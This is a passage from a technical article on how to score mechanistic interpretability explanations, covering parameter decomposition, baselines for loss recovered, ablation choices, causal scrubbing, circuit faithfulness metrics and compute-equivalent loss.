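With the bit counts they assign, separating the two parts gives the shortest description. They call the encoding naive and argue that the exact bit counts matter less than which description is shorter. But at 80 bits the single matrix is the shortest, so here the bit counts do determine the result. Only the comparison between the two divided versions doesn't depend on them, because the fully separate version has fewer weights and fewer wires.

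### Running time and memorised facts

Kolmogorov complexity ignores how long a program takes to run. The training script is short, but someone has to train the whole network to predict a single answer from it. Gauderis and colleagues acknowledge that standard complexity measures assume unlimited computing power and so are a poor model of people. They point to *epiplexity*, a recent alternative for observers with limited computing power.

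An older remedy, from the computer scientist Leonid Levin, adds the logarithm of the running time to the length of the program. For human readers, this is still far too small a penalty. An explanation that takes a year to follow at one step per second has about 32 million steps, which adds only 25 bits. People are often better off with a longer explanation that includes the intermediate results, and it may still be shorter than the network.

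Memorised facts are harder to shorten. Suppose a network has memorised the home cities of 10,000 invented people, each assigned at random from 16 cities. Each answer takes 4 bits, so a table of all the answers takes 40,000 bits. There are 2^40,000 possible tables but fewer than 2^39,990 descriptions shorter than 39,990 bits. Fewer than one table in a thousand can therefore be shortened by more than 10 bits, so an explanation that predicts every answer will almost certainly be about as long as the table.

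The explanation can still be shorter than the network. If the network uses 20,000 weights of 16 bits each to store the facts, those weights take 320,000 bits, eight times as many as the table. The explanation would have to be as long as the network only if the network stored the facts with no waste.

Separating the mechanism from the facts also helps. A short account can describe how the network gets from a name to a city, with the table of names and cities attached as data. A reader can understand the mechanism fully, and the table contains no further pattern to understand.

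### Splitting the weights into parts

*Parameter decomposition*, the splitting of a network's weights into components that Braun and colleagues introduced, aims for explanations that are short for each input, even if the full account is longer than the network. Their version, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), trains the components with three loss terms:

- The *faithfulness loss* is the average squared difference between the network's weights and the sum of the components.
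- The *minimality loss* measures how much the output changes when the network runs on only k components. APD chooses these by using gradients to estimate how much each component affects the output.
- The *simplicity loss* penalises active components for having a high rank. The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions it acts on, and a rank-one matrix reads from one direction and writes to one direction.

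Braun and colleagues derive the last two terms from a description length. For an input x, it is

L(x) = sum over active components of (α × rank + log2 C)

where C is the number of components, α is the number of bits for each strength, and a component's rank is its total over all layers. With 1,024 components and 8-bit strengths, five active rank-one components take 5 × (8 + 10) = 90 bits. Listing a strength for every component would take 8,192. Two rank-one components that always work together take 36 bits separately but 26 as one component of rank two, so the formula favours merging them. If α is zero, the formula favours merging everything, and the only component left is the original network.

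Only the description of which components are active on a given input, and how strongly, gets shorter. The formula, like the SAE bit counts, leaves out the contents of the components. A full list of the components can't be shorter than the shortest description of the weights, because the components add up to the weights. It is often longer than the weights themselves.

One of the toy networks, for example, compresses five inputs into two numbers with a matrix of 10 weights. Its ideal decomposition has five rank-one components. Each takes 7 numbers when written as a list of 2 and a list of 5, so the explanation uses 35 numbers to describe 10 weights. But when only one input is active, a reader needs only one component.

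APD found these five components. Their directions almost exactly matched the true ones, with an average cosine similarity of 0.998, but their magnitudes were about 11 per cent too small. In another toy network, which computes 100 functions with 50 neurons, APD found a component for each function.

Components can add up to the network, with only a few needed on each input, and still explain nothing. Braun and colleagues describe a set of specialist networks, each of which can do one of the original network's tasks but works in a completely different way. One more component could then be defined as the original weights minus the sum of all the specialists. The components would add up exactly, and each input would need only one specialist. To rule this out, Braun and colleagues require that the output stay the same when inactive components are removed, fully or partly and in any combination.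 There are far too many combinations to check, so APD relies on estimates.

*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) replaced the estimates with random tests. Its method, SPD, splits each matrix into rank-one subcomponents, and small auxiliary networks predict each one's importance for a given input as a number g from 0 to 1. SPD then multiplies each subcomponent by a random number between its g and 1, so a subcomponent with an importance of 1 stays intact, while one with an importance of 0 can shrink by any amount.

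SPD has four loss terms. It keeps the faithfulness loss and adds two that measure the change in the output, one with random multipliers in all layers at once and one with them in a single layer at a time. The fourth, the sum of the importances each raised to a power p, pushes the importances towards zero. Without this term, the method could get a perfect score by giving every subcomponent an importance of 1. On the toy network with five inputs, the subcomponents had the right directions and were less than 1 per cent too small.

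Bushnaq and colleagues also corrected one of the APD results. In the network with 50 neurons, APD had split the output matrix into about 100 components, roughly one for each function. SPD found a single component of rank 50 that serves all the functions. Bushnaq and colleagues had been unsure which result to expect, and they attribute APD's to a poor choice of k. When they set the penalty on importance too high, SPD also split the matrix into roughly one piece per function, but the decomposition's outputs then matched the network's less closely. A decomposition can therefore depend on its settings, which is harder to notice when nobody knows the network's mechanism in advance.

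Random tests can also miss rare failures. Suppose the output changes only when 20 particular subcomponents with a predicted importance of 0 all lose more than half their strength. Random multipliers would produce this combination about once in a million tries. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* therefore uses adversarial ablations, which search for the combinations that do the most damage. It applies the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million weights.

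The paper compares parameter decomposition with transcoders, auxiliary networks that imitate part of a model using sparse features. Parameter decomposition gave a better trade-off between the number of active parts and the accuracy of the outputs, with less feature splitting and similar interpretability. It also revealed attention mechanisms spread over several heads. The researchers also used the decomposition to manually edit the weights involved in predicting emotions, and report that the edit had a predictable effect.

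All these methods assume that a network's mechanisms add up linearly in its weights. Braun and colleagues found that this was approximately true of their toy networks, and they consider whether it holds for larger ones an open empirical question. The successful edit is some evidence that it holds in one small language model, but editing one behaviour tests only a few of the components.

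## The share of loss an explanation recovers and the baseline it is measured from

However short an explanation is, it still has to predict what the network does. Researchers usually report how well it does this as a percentage called *loss recovered*. They replace part of the network with the activations that the explanation implies, run the altered network on ordinary text and measure its loss. The formula is

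loss recovered = 1 − (L_expl − L_model) / (L_base − L_model)

where L_model is the loss of the intact network, L_expl is the loss with the explanation in place, and L_base is the loss of a baseline that counts as explaining nothing. An explanation that does as well as the network scores 100 per cent, and one that does only as well as the baseline scores 0.

Suppose a network has a loss of 2 nats. Replacing one layer's activations with an SAE's reconstruction raises the loss to 3, while setting them all to zero raises it to 13. Measured from the zeroed layer, the SAE recovers 10 of the 11 nats, or 91 per cent. But a table of how often each token follows each other token, which can be made without looking inside the network, might predict the same text with a loss of 4. Measured from that baseline, the same SAE recovers 1 of 2 nats, or 50 per cent.

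| Baseline | Loss of the baseline | Score of an explanation with a loss of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Activations set to zero | 13 | 91% |
| How often each token occurs (a unigram table) | 7 | 80% |
| How often each token follows the one before (a bigram table) | 4 | 50% |
| A small language model | 3 | 0% |

### Four ways to remove a component

Most baselines come from ablation, and the value that replaces the ablated activation makes a large difference. In the network that closes quotation marks, the type neuron has activation +1 for a double mark and −1 for a single one. Suppose that 80 of 100 test strings use double marks, that none contains an apostrophe, and that a total of t from the attention head gives a double mark a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−4t)). The intact network then has a loss of 0.018 nats. The last column of this table gives the score of an explanation with a loss of 0.2 nats.

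| Ablation | Value given to the type neuron | Loss | Score of the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 0.693 | 73% |
| Mean | 0.6, its average | 0.567 | 67% |
| Resample | Its value on a random other string | 1.298 | 86% |
| Optimal | 0.35, the constant with the lowest loss | 0.500 | 62% |

Resampling raises the loss most here because on 32 per cent of trials the network receives the wrong type and confidently predicts the wrong mark. The optimal constant makes the network assign double marks a probability of 0.8 on every trial, which is also the best guess for someone who knows only how common double marks are.

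Li and Janson (2024) proposed the last method in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*. They distinguish two ways ablation can damage a network. *Deletion* removes information the network needs. *Spoofing* inserts false information, so that the network treats the input as a different one or enters a state that never occurred in training. They want to measure a component's importance by the effect of deletion alone.

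Li and Janson argue for the optimal constant on the grounds that a stand-in value that doesn't depend on the input carries no information about it, so deletion is complete whichever value researchers choose. A random stand-in gives an average loss at least as high as the best single constant does. Any loss above that of the best constant must therefore come from spoofing. In practice, they start from the mean and adjust the constant by gradient descent.

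They tested this on GPT-2 small with the John-and-Mary task. For the median component, the rise in loss from optimal ablation was 11.1 per cent of the rise from zero ablation, 17.7 per cent of that from resampling and 33.0 per cent of that from mean ablation. By their argument, about nine tenths of the apparent effect of zero ablation was spoofing. They concede that the optimal constant may still give the network slightly misleading information, since every value may convey something. Among all stand-ins that ignore the input, the optimal constant gives the lowest baseline and so the strictest score.

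### Why the zero baseline has lasted

Zero ablation can make an explanation of a real model look much better than it is. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), list zero-ablation losses for Gemma-7B, whose normal loss on their data is 2.54 nats. Gemma's vocabulary has about 256,000 tokens, so giving them all equal probability produces a loss of ln 256,000, or 12.45 nats. Setting the residual stream to zero at layer 27, the last layer, produces the same loss. Doing so at layer 13 produces a loss of 30.36 nats, far worse than a uniform guess, because the later layers make confident wrong predictions from a state they never normally receive. With 30.36 as the baseline, an explanation that gave every token equal probability would recover 64 per cent of the loss.

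Rajamanoharan and colleagues used zero ablation as their baseline, though they consider it too weak and the mean better justified. As an SAE's number of active features falls towards zero, its score would also fall towards zero with the mean as the baseline, but it stays positive with zero ablation. The researchers also warn against comparing scores from different parts of a network. By their figures for layer 20 of Gemma-7B, an explanation that raised the loss by 0.02 nats at each site would get different scores at different sites.

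| Activations replaced | Loss after zero ablation | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream | 19.59 | 99.9% |
| Multi-layer perceptron output | 2.69 | 86% |
| Attention output | 2.57 | 33% |

The researchers kept the zero baseline because they were comparing two kinds of SAE at the same site, where changing the baseline rescales the scores without changing which SAE scores higher. For example, if the intact loss is 2, SAEs with losses of 2.8 and 3 score 93 and 91 per cent against a baseline of 13, and 60 and 50 per cent against a baseline of 4. One of the researchers said in an online discussion that they also wanted continuity with earlier work at Anthropic, and that a zero baseline is easier to explain than a mean, which requires specifying the data to average over. They printed the raw losses so that readers could convert the scores, and in later work they reported the increase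 in loss instead.

This is a good defence of using the score to rank SAEs, but it doesn't make 91 per cent a measure of how much of a layer an SAE explains. A critic in the same discussion guessed that GPT-2 would recover about 90 per cent of GPT-4's loss on this scale, despite having only a tiny fraction of GPT-4's abilities. The critic preferred to convert the loss into an equivalent amount of training compute.

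Unigram and bigram tables avoid the problem of unnatural activations, and their losses don't depend on the layer under study. They suit explanations of a whole network or of the residual stream, which carries nearly everything the later layers use, but not explanations of a minor component. Removing the attention output at layer 20 of Gemma-7B raises the loss by only 0.03 nats, so if the baseline is a table with a loss of 4 nats, an explanation that deleted this output would recover 98 per cent of the loss.

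### Causal scrubbing

An explanation implies that some components don't matter and that others stand for particular quantities. *Causal Scrubbing* (2022), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes a way to test both claims at once. Researchers draw a diagram of the network's computation and a simpler one of what they think it computes, then match the parts of the simpler diagram to parts of the first. If two inputs agree on the quantity that a component supposedly stands for, swapping the component's activations between those inputs shouldn't affect the network's performance.

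Their example is a small network that takes three numbers and answers true or false. According to the hypothesis, component A tests whether the first number is greater than 3, component B tests whether the second is, and component D answers true if either test succeeds. Component C and the third number don't matter. Starting from the input (5, 6, 7), for which the correct answer is true, one run of the test could go as follows:

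1. D should stand for "true", so the algorithm picks a random input for which the hypothesis also gives true, such as (8, 0, 4).
2. On that input, A should stand for "yes" and B for "no". For A, the algorithm picks a random input whose first number is greater than 3, such as (9, 1, 2). For B, it picks one whose second number isn't, such as (2, 3, 6).
3. A receives the 9, with its other two numbers taken from a random input. B receives the 3, with its other two numbers also taken from a random input.
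4. C runs on yet another random input.
5. D computes its answer from these mixed activations, and the algorithm compares it with the correct answer for (5, 6, 7).

The average loss over many such runs is L_expl. If A really tested whether the first number was greater than 6, the algorithm would sometimes give A a 5 when A's output should be "yes". D would then sometimes answer false, which would raise the loss.

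Redwood Research prefers resampling to zero or mean ablation because, by "doesn't matter", it means that a component carries no relevant information about the particular input, not that the network would work without the component. A resampled activation keeps its usual range and variation but loses its connection with the correct answer. As the quotation-mark example shows, resampling the parts that an explanation leaves out tends to raise L_expl, which lowers the score, but resampling to set the baseline tends to raise L_base, which raises the score.

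Causal scrubbing was first applied to a small transformer that decides whether a sequence of brackets is balanced. The hypothesis was that two attention heads check whether the sequence starts with an opening bracket and has as many opening as closing ones, while a third checks that the nesting depth never becomes negative. With an added account of how the first two heads get their information, the hypothesis recovered 88 per cent of the loss. With an account for the third head instead, it recovered 84 per cent, and with both, 72 per cent. A more detailed hypothesis can score lower because it permits more swaps of activations between inputs, and each swap can reveal an error.

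For these scores, 0 per cent is the network's loss when the correct answers are shuffled, which is very high because the network is confident about nearly everything. The researchers later acknowledged that the most detailed hypothesis left a loss of 1.22, whereas always giving "balanced" a probability of 26 per cent, its frequency in the data, has a loss of only 0.573. Measured from that constant guess, the score falls from 72 per cent to −113 per cent. The researchers still considered the explanation meaningful and expected the scrubbed network to do much better than a constant guess if its overconfident outputs were rescaled, but they did not report testing this.

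The second application was to *induction heads*, attention heads that continue repeated text. If "Dursley" appeared earlier and the text now ends in "Durs", an induction head finds the earlier "urs" and copies what followed it, "ley". Two internal signals, the *query* and *key*, determine where the head attends, and a third, the *value*, determines what it copies. On the simple account, the query and value come directly from the tokens, while the key comes from an earlier head that attends to the previous token.

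*Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* reports a test of this in a two-layer model. On text selected to end in tokens where induction often helps, the model's loss was 0.160, and it rose to 0.213 when the researchers resampled the outputs of the induction heads. The scores are shares of this 0.053 gap.

| Hypothesis about the induction heads' inputs | Query | Key | Value | All together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
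| The simple account | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| Adds the average effect of all first-layer heads | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| Lets the query and key use the last three tokens | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| Also leaves four first-layer heads intact | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
| Instead treats three of those heads as if they attended only to the current token | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |

They preferred the last hypothesis to the one that scored 91 per cent because it is more specific about what the first-layer heads do. The simple account's score of 35 per cent is informative because the baseline removes only the induction heads. If the baseline had destroyed the whole model, the same failure would have looked negligible.

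A high score still doesn't prove a hypothesis. Causal scrubbing can't distinguish two features that always occur together in the data, and leaving out a component that works against the correct answer can raise the score. Buck Shlegeris, a co-author, later wrote that the method's main contribution was negative, because it had helped convince his team that faithful explanations of realistic models were out of reach. He thought others avoided it partly because it made their explanations look bad. Another researcher replied that people had used it successfully on toy models, and that the published explanation of modular arithmetic held up well.

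### How one circuit gets different scores

Wang and colleagues' circuit for the John-and-Mary task kept 87 per cent of the model's preference for the right name. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, tested how much that number owed to the method. They list six choices:

- how finely to divide the network
- whether to ablate components or the connections between them
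- which stand-in value to use
- which token positions to ablate
- whether to damage a normal run or repair a damaged one
- whether to ablate the circuit or everything outside it

They compared seven published studies and found that no two had made the same choices.

On the same circuit, resampling gave lower scores than mean ablation, though the difference was statistically significant only for ablations of whole components. Ablating every token position, instead of only those outside the circuit's specification, also lowered the scores, while ablating connections instead of whole components raised them. Ablating connections at specific token positions gave a median score well over 100 per cent, even though this setting best matched what Wang and colleagues had claimed about the circuit.

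A score above 100 per cent means that the preference for the correct answer is stronger in the circuit than in the full model. This can happen when a circuit leaves out components that reduce the preference for that answer. If some heads add 5.0 to the preference for "Mary" and others subtract 1.4, the full model's preference is 3.6, and a circuit containing only the first group scores 139 per cent. SAEs can also exceed 100 per cent. Rajamanoharan and colleagues found this at one site in Gemma-7B, where replacing the activations with their mean lowered the loss. They attributed it to a mismatch between their data and the data Google used to train the model.

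The score also depends on whether averaging comes before or after division. Suppose the model's preference is 4 on one prompt and 0.5 on another, and the circuit's is 3 on the first and 1 on the second. Dividing the average preferences gives 2/2.25, or 89 per cent. Averaging the two percentages, 75 and 200, gives 138 per cent. Wang and colleagues divided the averages, and Miller and colleagues got substantially higher scores by averaging the percentages. Some individual prompts scored tens of thousands of per cent. Even the usual method of dividing the averages can hide large errors in both directions.

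*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* avoids dividing by a small number.

One score in that 2024 paper is the absolute difference between the model's preference and the circuit's, averaged over prompts, where 0 is best. In the example above, it is (1 + 0.5)/2, or 0.75. This score needs no baseline, but a reader has to know the task to judge whether 0.75 is large.

Miller and colleagues also studied tiny transformers that researchers had compiled from known programs, whose correct circuits should have been beyond dispute. In one of them, a connection carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every input. The circuit must include this connection under zero ablation, which destroys the positional information, but not under resampling, which leaves it unchanged. Earlier researchers had tested three circuit-finding algorithms based on resampling against the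 circuit required under zero ablation, and all three had appeared to make mistakes. When Miller and colleagues used the same type of ablation for the algorithms and the reference circuit, and applied all three algorithms to connections, each recovered the circuit perfectly.

They conclude that the choice of ablation partly defines the task. In the John-and-Mary case, zero ablation suits a researcher who wants the circuit to include the mechanism that makes the model output a name at all. Mean ablation suits one who takes that mechanism for granted and wants to know how the model picks the right name. Li and Janson's optimal constant is similar to the mean here, because they fit it to the same narrow set of sentences and it can preserve whatever those sentences have in common. It is the best choice for their question about importance, but not for every question about a circuit.

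### What recent benchmarks use

*MIB* (2025), a benchmark for mechanistic interpretability, notes that researchers often define faithfulness ad hoc, and it splits the concept into two measures. Both use a curve that plots faithfulness against circuit size, where a faithfulness of 1 means that the circuit matches the full model. The *integrated circuit performance ratio* (CPR) is the area under the curve, and higher is better. The *integrated circuit-model distance* (CMD) is the area between the curve and the line at 1, and 0 is best.

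CPR rewards a circuit for scoring higher than the full model, while CMD counts the excess as an error. Suppose two methods both have a faithfulness of 0 with no connections and 1 with all of them, but with half the connections one reaches 1.2 and the other 0.8. Applying the trapezoidal rule to the errors at these three points gives both methods a CMD of 0.35. Applying it to the faithfulness scores gives CPRs of 0.85 and 0.65.

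*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), which reports on a competition to locate circuits, uses both measures. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) objects that a method gets a worse CMD when it correctly finds components that oppose the answer, because including them in a circuit lowers faithfulness. Measuring circuits of many sizes avoids the arbitrary choice of a single size, but researchers must still choose an ablation. *MIB* treats the altered input that supplies the stand-in activations as part of the task's definition.

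Work on SAEs has not settled on a stricter baseline. *Beyond Redundancy* (2025), which introduces a new kind of SAE, still measures loss recovered against zeroed activations. *SAEBench* (2025) adds other measures instead, and *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) counts six proxies for quality in the benchmark. One of them tests whether a classifier can recognise attributes such as a text's language from only a few features. In *SAEBench*'s results, SAEs with a hierarchical dictionary were much better at separating concepts but slightly worse at reconstruction.

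A better baseline would not remove the need for such tests. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) uses artificial activations generated from known features, which makes it possible to check directly whether an SAE has found those features. One type of SAE, which picks features one at a time to reduce the remaining error, improved its reconstruction by exploiting accidental overlaps between features, without learning the true ones.

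## Loss expressed as equivalent training compute

An explanation that recovers 99 per cent of a network's loss may still miss most of what the network learned late in training. *Compute-equivalent loss* makes this visible. Researchers run the network with the explanation in place, measure the loss, and work out how much training compute (the number of arithmetic operations spent on training) an ordinary model would need to reach the same loss. The score is that amount as a fraction of the compute used to train the original network.

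### Why equal steps in loss are not equally hard

When developers spend more compute on training, loss falls quickly at first and then more and more slowly. A *scaling law* describes the curve:

L(C) = E + a C^(−α)

where L(C) is the loss of a model trained with compute C. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The constants a and α come from fitting the curve to real training runs.

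Suppose, for illustration, that E = 1.69 and α = 0.15; the actual values vary by model family and dataset. Each tenfold increase in compute then removes 29 per cent of the loss above E, and halving that excess takes about 100 times the compute. Lowering the loss from 4.1 to 4.0 takes 1.3 times the compute, while lowering it from 2.1 to 2.0 takes 6.4 times.

To convert a loss into compute, solve the law for C and divide the explanation's value by the original model's. The constant a cancels, which leaves

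C_expl / C_model = ((L_model − E) / (L_expl − E))^(1/α)

If the network has a loss of 2.0 and the explanation raises it to 2.1, the score is (0.31/0.41)^6.67, or 15.5 per cent. The table compares this score with loss recovered from a baseline of 13.

| Loss with the explanation in place | Loss recovered | Compute-equivalent score |
|---|---|---|
| 2.00 | 100% | 100% |
| 2.01 | 99.9% | 81% |
| 2.05 | 99.5% | 37% |
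| 2.10 | 99.1% | 15.5% |
| 2.50 | 95.5% | 0.17% |
| 3.00 | 90.9% | 0.007% |

As loss rises from 2.1 to 3, loss recovered drops by about 8 percentage points, but the equivalent training compute falls by a factor of more than 2,000.

### The GPT-4 autoencoder

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, argued for this measure as an alternative to loss recovered from zero ablation. They trained an SAE with 16 million features on the residual stream of GPT-4, five sixths of the way through the network. When they replaced the activations there with the SAE's reconstruction, GPT-4's loss rose to that of a model trained with 10 per cent of GPT-4's compute. By the zero-ablation measure, the same SAE recovered 98.2 per cent of the loss.

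The two figures are compatible. On the illustrative curve, a model trained with a tenth of the compute has a loss of 2.13. For an explanation with that loss, the loss recovered is 98.8 per cent, measured from a baseline of 13.

OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024), which announced the result, estimated that a full map of the concepts in a leading model might need billions or trillions of features. Gao and colleagues also found that larger models in the GPT-4 family needed larger SAEs to reach the same reconstruction error. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so the 10 per cent figure doesn't describe what SAEs do in current models.

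The score also includes the contribution of features that nobody has interpreted. In a separate test on GPT-2 small, Gao and colleagues described each feature with a rule made of short token patterns with wildcards, then ran the model on the activations that the rules predicted. In the best case, the model did better than a bigram table, but the rules did not account for most of what the SAE had captured. Such rules can express only very simple patterns, so the result probably underestimates how much of the SAE a person could explain.

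Lucius Bushnaq, one of the developers of parameter decomposition, has estimated that most SAEs would score between 0.01 and 0.1, or worse. This is a guess extrapolated from published scaling curves rather than a survey, because he found most papers' results hard to convert. Many papers report loss recovered without the original loss or the baseline. If the original loss is 2, 99 per cent loss recovered means a rise of 0.11 nats with a baseline of 13, but 0.28 nats with a baseline of 30. On the illustrative curve, these rises correspond to 13 per cent and 1.4 per cent of the original training compute.

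Bushnaq argues that an SAE could miss half or even nine tenths of a model's features while raising the loss by only a fraction of a nat. His estimate is for one SAE at one layer, but tracing a circuit from feature to feature requires inserting SAEs at several layers, which may damage the model further.

### Later figures

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* reports newer figures for its decomposition of a small language model as *pretraining compute recovered*, a measure read from the model's own training curve. A score of 27 per cent means the decomposed model predicts text as well as the original did 27 per cent of the way through training.

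| What runs in place of the original weights | Loss | Pretraining compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| The original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents at full strength | 2.72 | 82% |
| Subcomponents weakened at random, less important ones by more | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only subcomponents with an importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only subcomponents with an importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

The 82 per cent is the score with every subcomponent running, so it doesn't measure a sparse explanation. It falls short of 100 only because the subcomponents don't add up exactly to the original weights. This error is only about 0.01 nats, but it is equivalent to losing 18 per cent of the training compute. The 12 per cent is probably the fairest figure for an explanation that uses few parts. It corresponds to an average of 205 subcomponents for each token, about 2 per cent of those in use.

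The paper identifies only one other published figure, the 10 per cent for GPT-4, and describes its own result as favourable because its method replaces nearly the whole model instead of one layer. This is a real advantage, but the two models differ enormously in size, and the two scores may not be on the same scale. A checkpoint from partway through training usually has a higher loss than a model designed for that smaller amount of compute, so measuring against a model's own training curve tends to give a higher score than using a scaling law.

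Other recent papers use different measures. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) still reports loss recovered from zero ablation. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026) avoids the problem of scale by comparing the circuit sizes of different methods at matched losses, usually to within 0.001 nats. On the illustrative curve, a rise of 0.001 nats from a loss of 2 corresponds to a reduction of about 2 per cent in training compute.

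*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) uses KL divergence, which measures how far the altered network's probabilities are from the original's. In Gemma 3 4B, the model's own neurons did worse than transcoders when only some neurons were kept active. Training a linear map to correct the neurons' output gave them a lower KL divergence than the transcoders, although they still reproduced the activations less closely. KL divergence tracks behaviour better than reconstruction error does, but it has the same problem of scale as raw loss. A divergence of 0.1 nats may represent a small part of what a weak model has learned and a large part of what a strong one has.

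### Whether a weaker model would do as well

The scale matters most to people who hope to use explanations to check that a powerful model is safe. Ryan Greenblatt, Neel Nanda and colleagues (2023) argued about this in an online dialogue, *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* Greenblatt's challenge was roughly as follows:

- Measured from a unigram or bigram table, GPT-3.5 recovers about 98 per cent of GPT-4's loss on web text.
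- An explanation of GPT-4 that recovers less than this therefore predicts text no better than GPT-3.5.
- It may account only for abilities that GPT-3.5 already had, and those were not the ones that raised safety concerns.

Greenblatt called the 98 per cent a ballpark figure that he still had to check, and it depends heavily on the baseline. On the illustrative curve, a model with a tenth of the compute recovers 97 per cent of the loss when the baseline is a unigram table with a loss of 7, but 94 per cent when it is a bigram table with a loss of 4. The argument holds without an exact threshold, as long as a much weaker model would score nearly as high as the original.

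It also doesn't prove that an explanation with a low score misses the new abilities. Greenblatt accepted that such an explanation might include a good deal that is specific to GPT-4, but he argued that nobody could tell from the score.

Nanda found the challenge compelling but doubted that GPT-4 was simply 1 per cent better everywhere. He thought that much of the difference relevant to safety came from a few crucial places where GPT-4 was right and GPT-3.5 was wrong. He cited a study of much smaller models, in which the larger ones predicted more tokens with almost no loss rather than improving slightly on every token. If he is right, researchers could concentrate on those places, but they would first have to find them, and the average loss over web text doesn't help with that.

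Nanda also suggested that some of the lost performance might come from clumsy ablations rather than from a mechanism the explanation had missed. But Buck Shlegeris saw no reason to think the damage came from anything other than an important error in the explanation.

Arthur Conmy, who worked on the SAEs for Gemma-7B, also replied in the comments that performance on all text doesn't matter if researchers judge an SAE by how well it explains specific, narrow tasks. Greenblatt agreed in principle. In the dialogue he had put GPT-4's success rate on a set of interview-level programming problems at 50 per cent and GPT-3.5's at 20 per cent, so an explanation of GPT-4 that solved 40 per cent would have to include something that GPT-3.5 lacked. But he expected this to be much harder than recovering 80 per cent of the loss on web text, because solving a programming problem depends on many parts of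 the model working together.

Conmy's other reply was that dangerous abilities may appear suddenly. If an ability appeared only in models trained with at least half of GPT-4's compute, a model trained with a tenth would lack it. GPT-4 with an SAE inserted could match that weaker model's loss and still have the ability, so the score of 10 per cent would make the SAE look worse than it was. Greenblatt could see the intuition but doubted that it would make much difference, and neither offered data.

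Both of Conmy's replies give researchers a reason to test particular abilities instead of average loss. Shlegeris proposed such a test. Researchers would choose a task that a large model does far better than a small one, extract an explanation from the large model, and use it to bring the small model 80 per cent of the way to the large one's performance. He and Greenblatt expected an attempt to fail. Greenblatt also suggested a comparison that needs no scaling curve. He would be very impressed if researchers could explain every component of GPT-2 medium well enough for the explained version to match GPT-2 small, the next model down.

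### Difficulties with the conversion

Producing a scaling curve takes a lot of compute because it requires training many models of different sizes on the same kind of data. The developer of a large model may already have one, but outside researchers usually don't. Borrowing a curve from another family of models is risky because the score is very sensitive to the irreducible loss, E. For a rise in loss from 2.0 to 2.1, an E of 1.5 gives a score of 30 per cent, while an E of 1.8 gives 7 per cent.

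Reading the score from the model's own training curve takes much less compute, but it requires saved checkpoints or a record of the loss during training. The score also depends on how the developers trained the model. If they kept training a small model long after its loss had almost stopped falling, even a tiny rise in loss would be equivalent to losing a large share of the training compute. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* warns that comparing scores across models assumes that their training was about equally efficient.

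Scores are no easier to compare across insertion points than with loss recovered. On the illustrative curve, a rise of 0.03 nats from a loss of 2, about what removing an attention output in Gemma-7B causes, corresponds to training with 54 per cent of the compute. An explanation that deleted such a component would score five times as high as the GPT-4 SAE. The measure is more informative for the residual stream or a whole model.

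The measured loss depends on the choice of text. Gao and colleagues used passages of 64 tokens throughout, and acknowledge that these may be too short to show GPT-4's most interesting behaviour. For example, a feature that tracks the plot of a long story would contribute little on such passages, so an SAE could miss it and still score almost as well.

Two models with the same loss can have different abilities. A model trained with a tenth of the compute never learned certain things. A large model with an SAE inserted did learn them, but it may have lost some and kept others, and may make mistakes that no ordinary model makes. Researchers can partly check for this by using the model with the SAE inserted. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* compares passages written by the original and decomposed models and finds them similar in most cases, though the comparison is informal and the model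 is small.

The score can also improve without any gain in understanding. The intact network scores 100 per cent, and so does an SAE whose features are the network's own neurons. Researchers can also raise the score by fine-tuning the model to suit its SAE. They therefore need to report a compute-equivalent score alongside some measure of how simple or readable the explanation is. One researcher who supported the measure suggested judging each feature by whether people can state necessary and sufficient conditions for it to be active. Another thought that SAEs could be useful even with low scores, and preferred to judge them by how much they help with practical tasks.

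## What an average score leaves unexplained

Loss recovered and compute-equivalent loss are both averages over a body of text, and two explanations with the same average can leave out very different things. An explanation can be complete or incomplete in three senses:

- *Over inputs*, it is complete if it predicts what the network does on every input, including rare ones.
- *Over internal parts*, it is complete if it includes every component that contributes to the behaviour, or would contribute if another component failed.
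- *Over levels of detail*, it is complete if it also explains how each component does its job.

The circuit for closing quotation marks, with apostrophes at 0.4, predicts the network's answers on all 100 test strings. It would still be missing a part if the network had a spare attention head that took over whenever the main one failed. It also lacks detail, because it doesn't explain how the detector neuron's weights make it respond to quotation marks.

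Wang and colleagues' completeness check on the John-and-Mary circuit looks for missing parts. Bau Lab's *Circuit Discovery*, an introduction from a research group at Northeastern University, gives its formula:

F(C \ K) − F(M \ K)

Here M is the full model, C is the circuit, K is any set of components from the circuit, F is the preference for the right name, and the backslash means "without". For a complete circuit, the difference is small for every K. Suppose the main head adds 3 to the preference, and a backup head adds 2.5 only when the main head is removed. A circuit containing only the main head scores 3, the same as the full model. But without the main head, the circuit scores 0 and the model scores 2.5. A circuit of 26 components has about 67 million possible sets K, so researchers can check only a sample.

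Chen, Zhu and colleagues, in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, analyse the problem using AND, OR and ADDER gates. If a behaviour needs both of two components (AND), removing either one stops it. If their effects add up (ADDER), removing either one weakens it. But if either component is enough by itself (OR), removing only one has no effect. A search that removes components one at a time, and keeps those whose removal matters, would drop whichever of the two it tested first and keep only the other.

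### A rare behaviour and a high score

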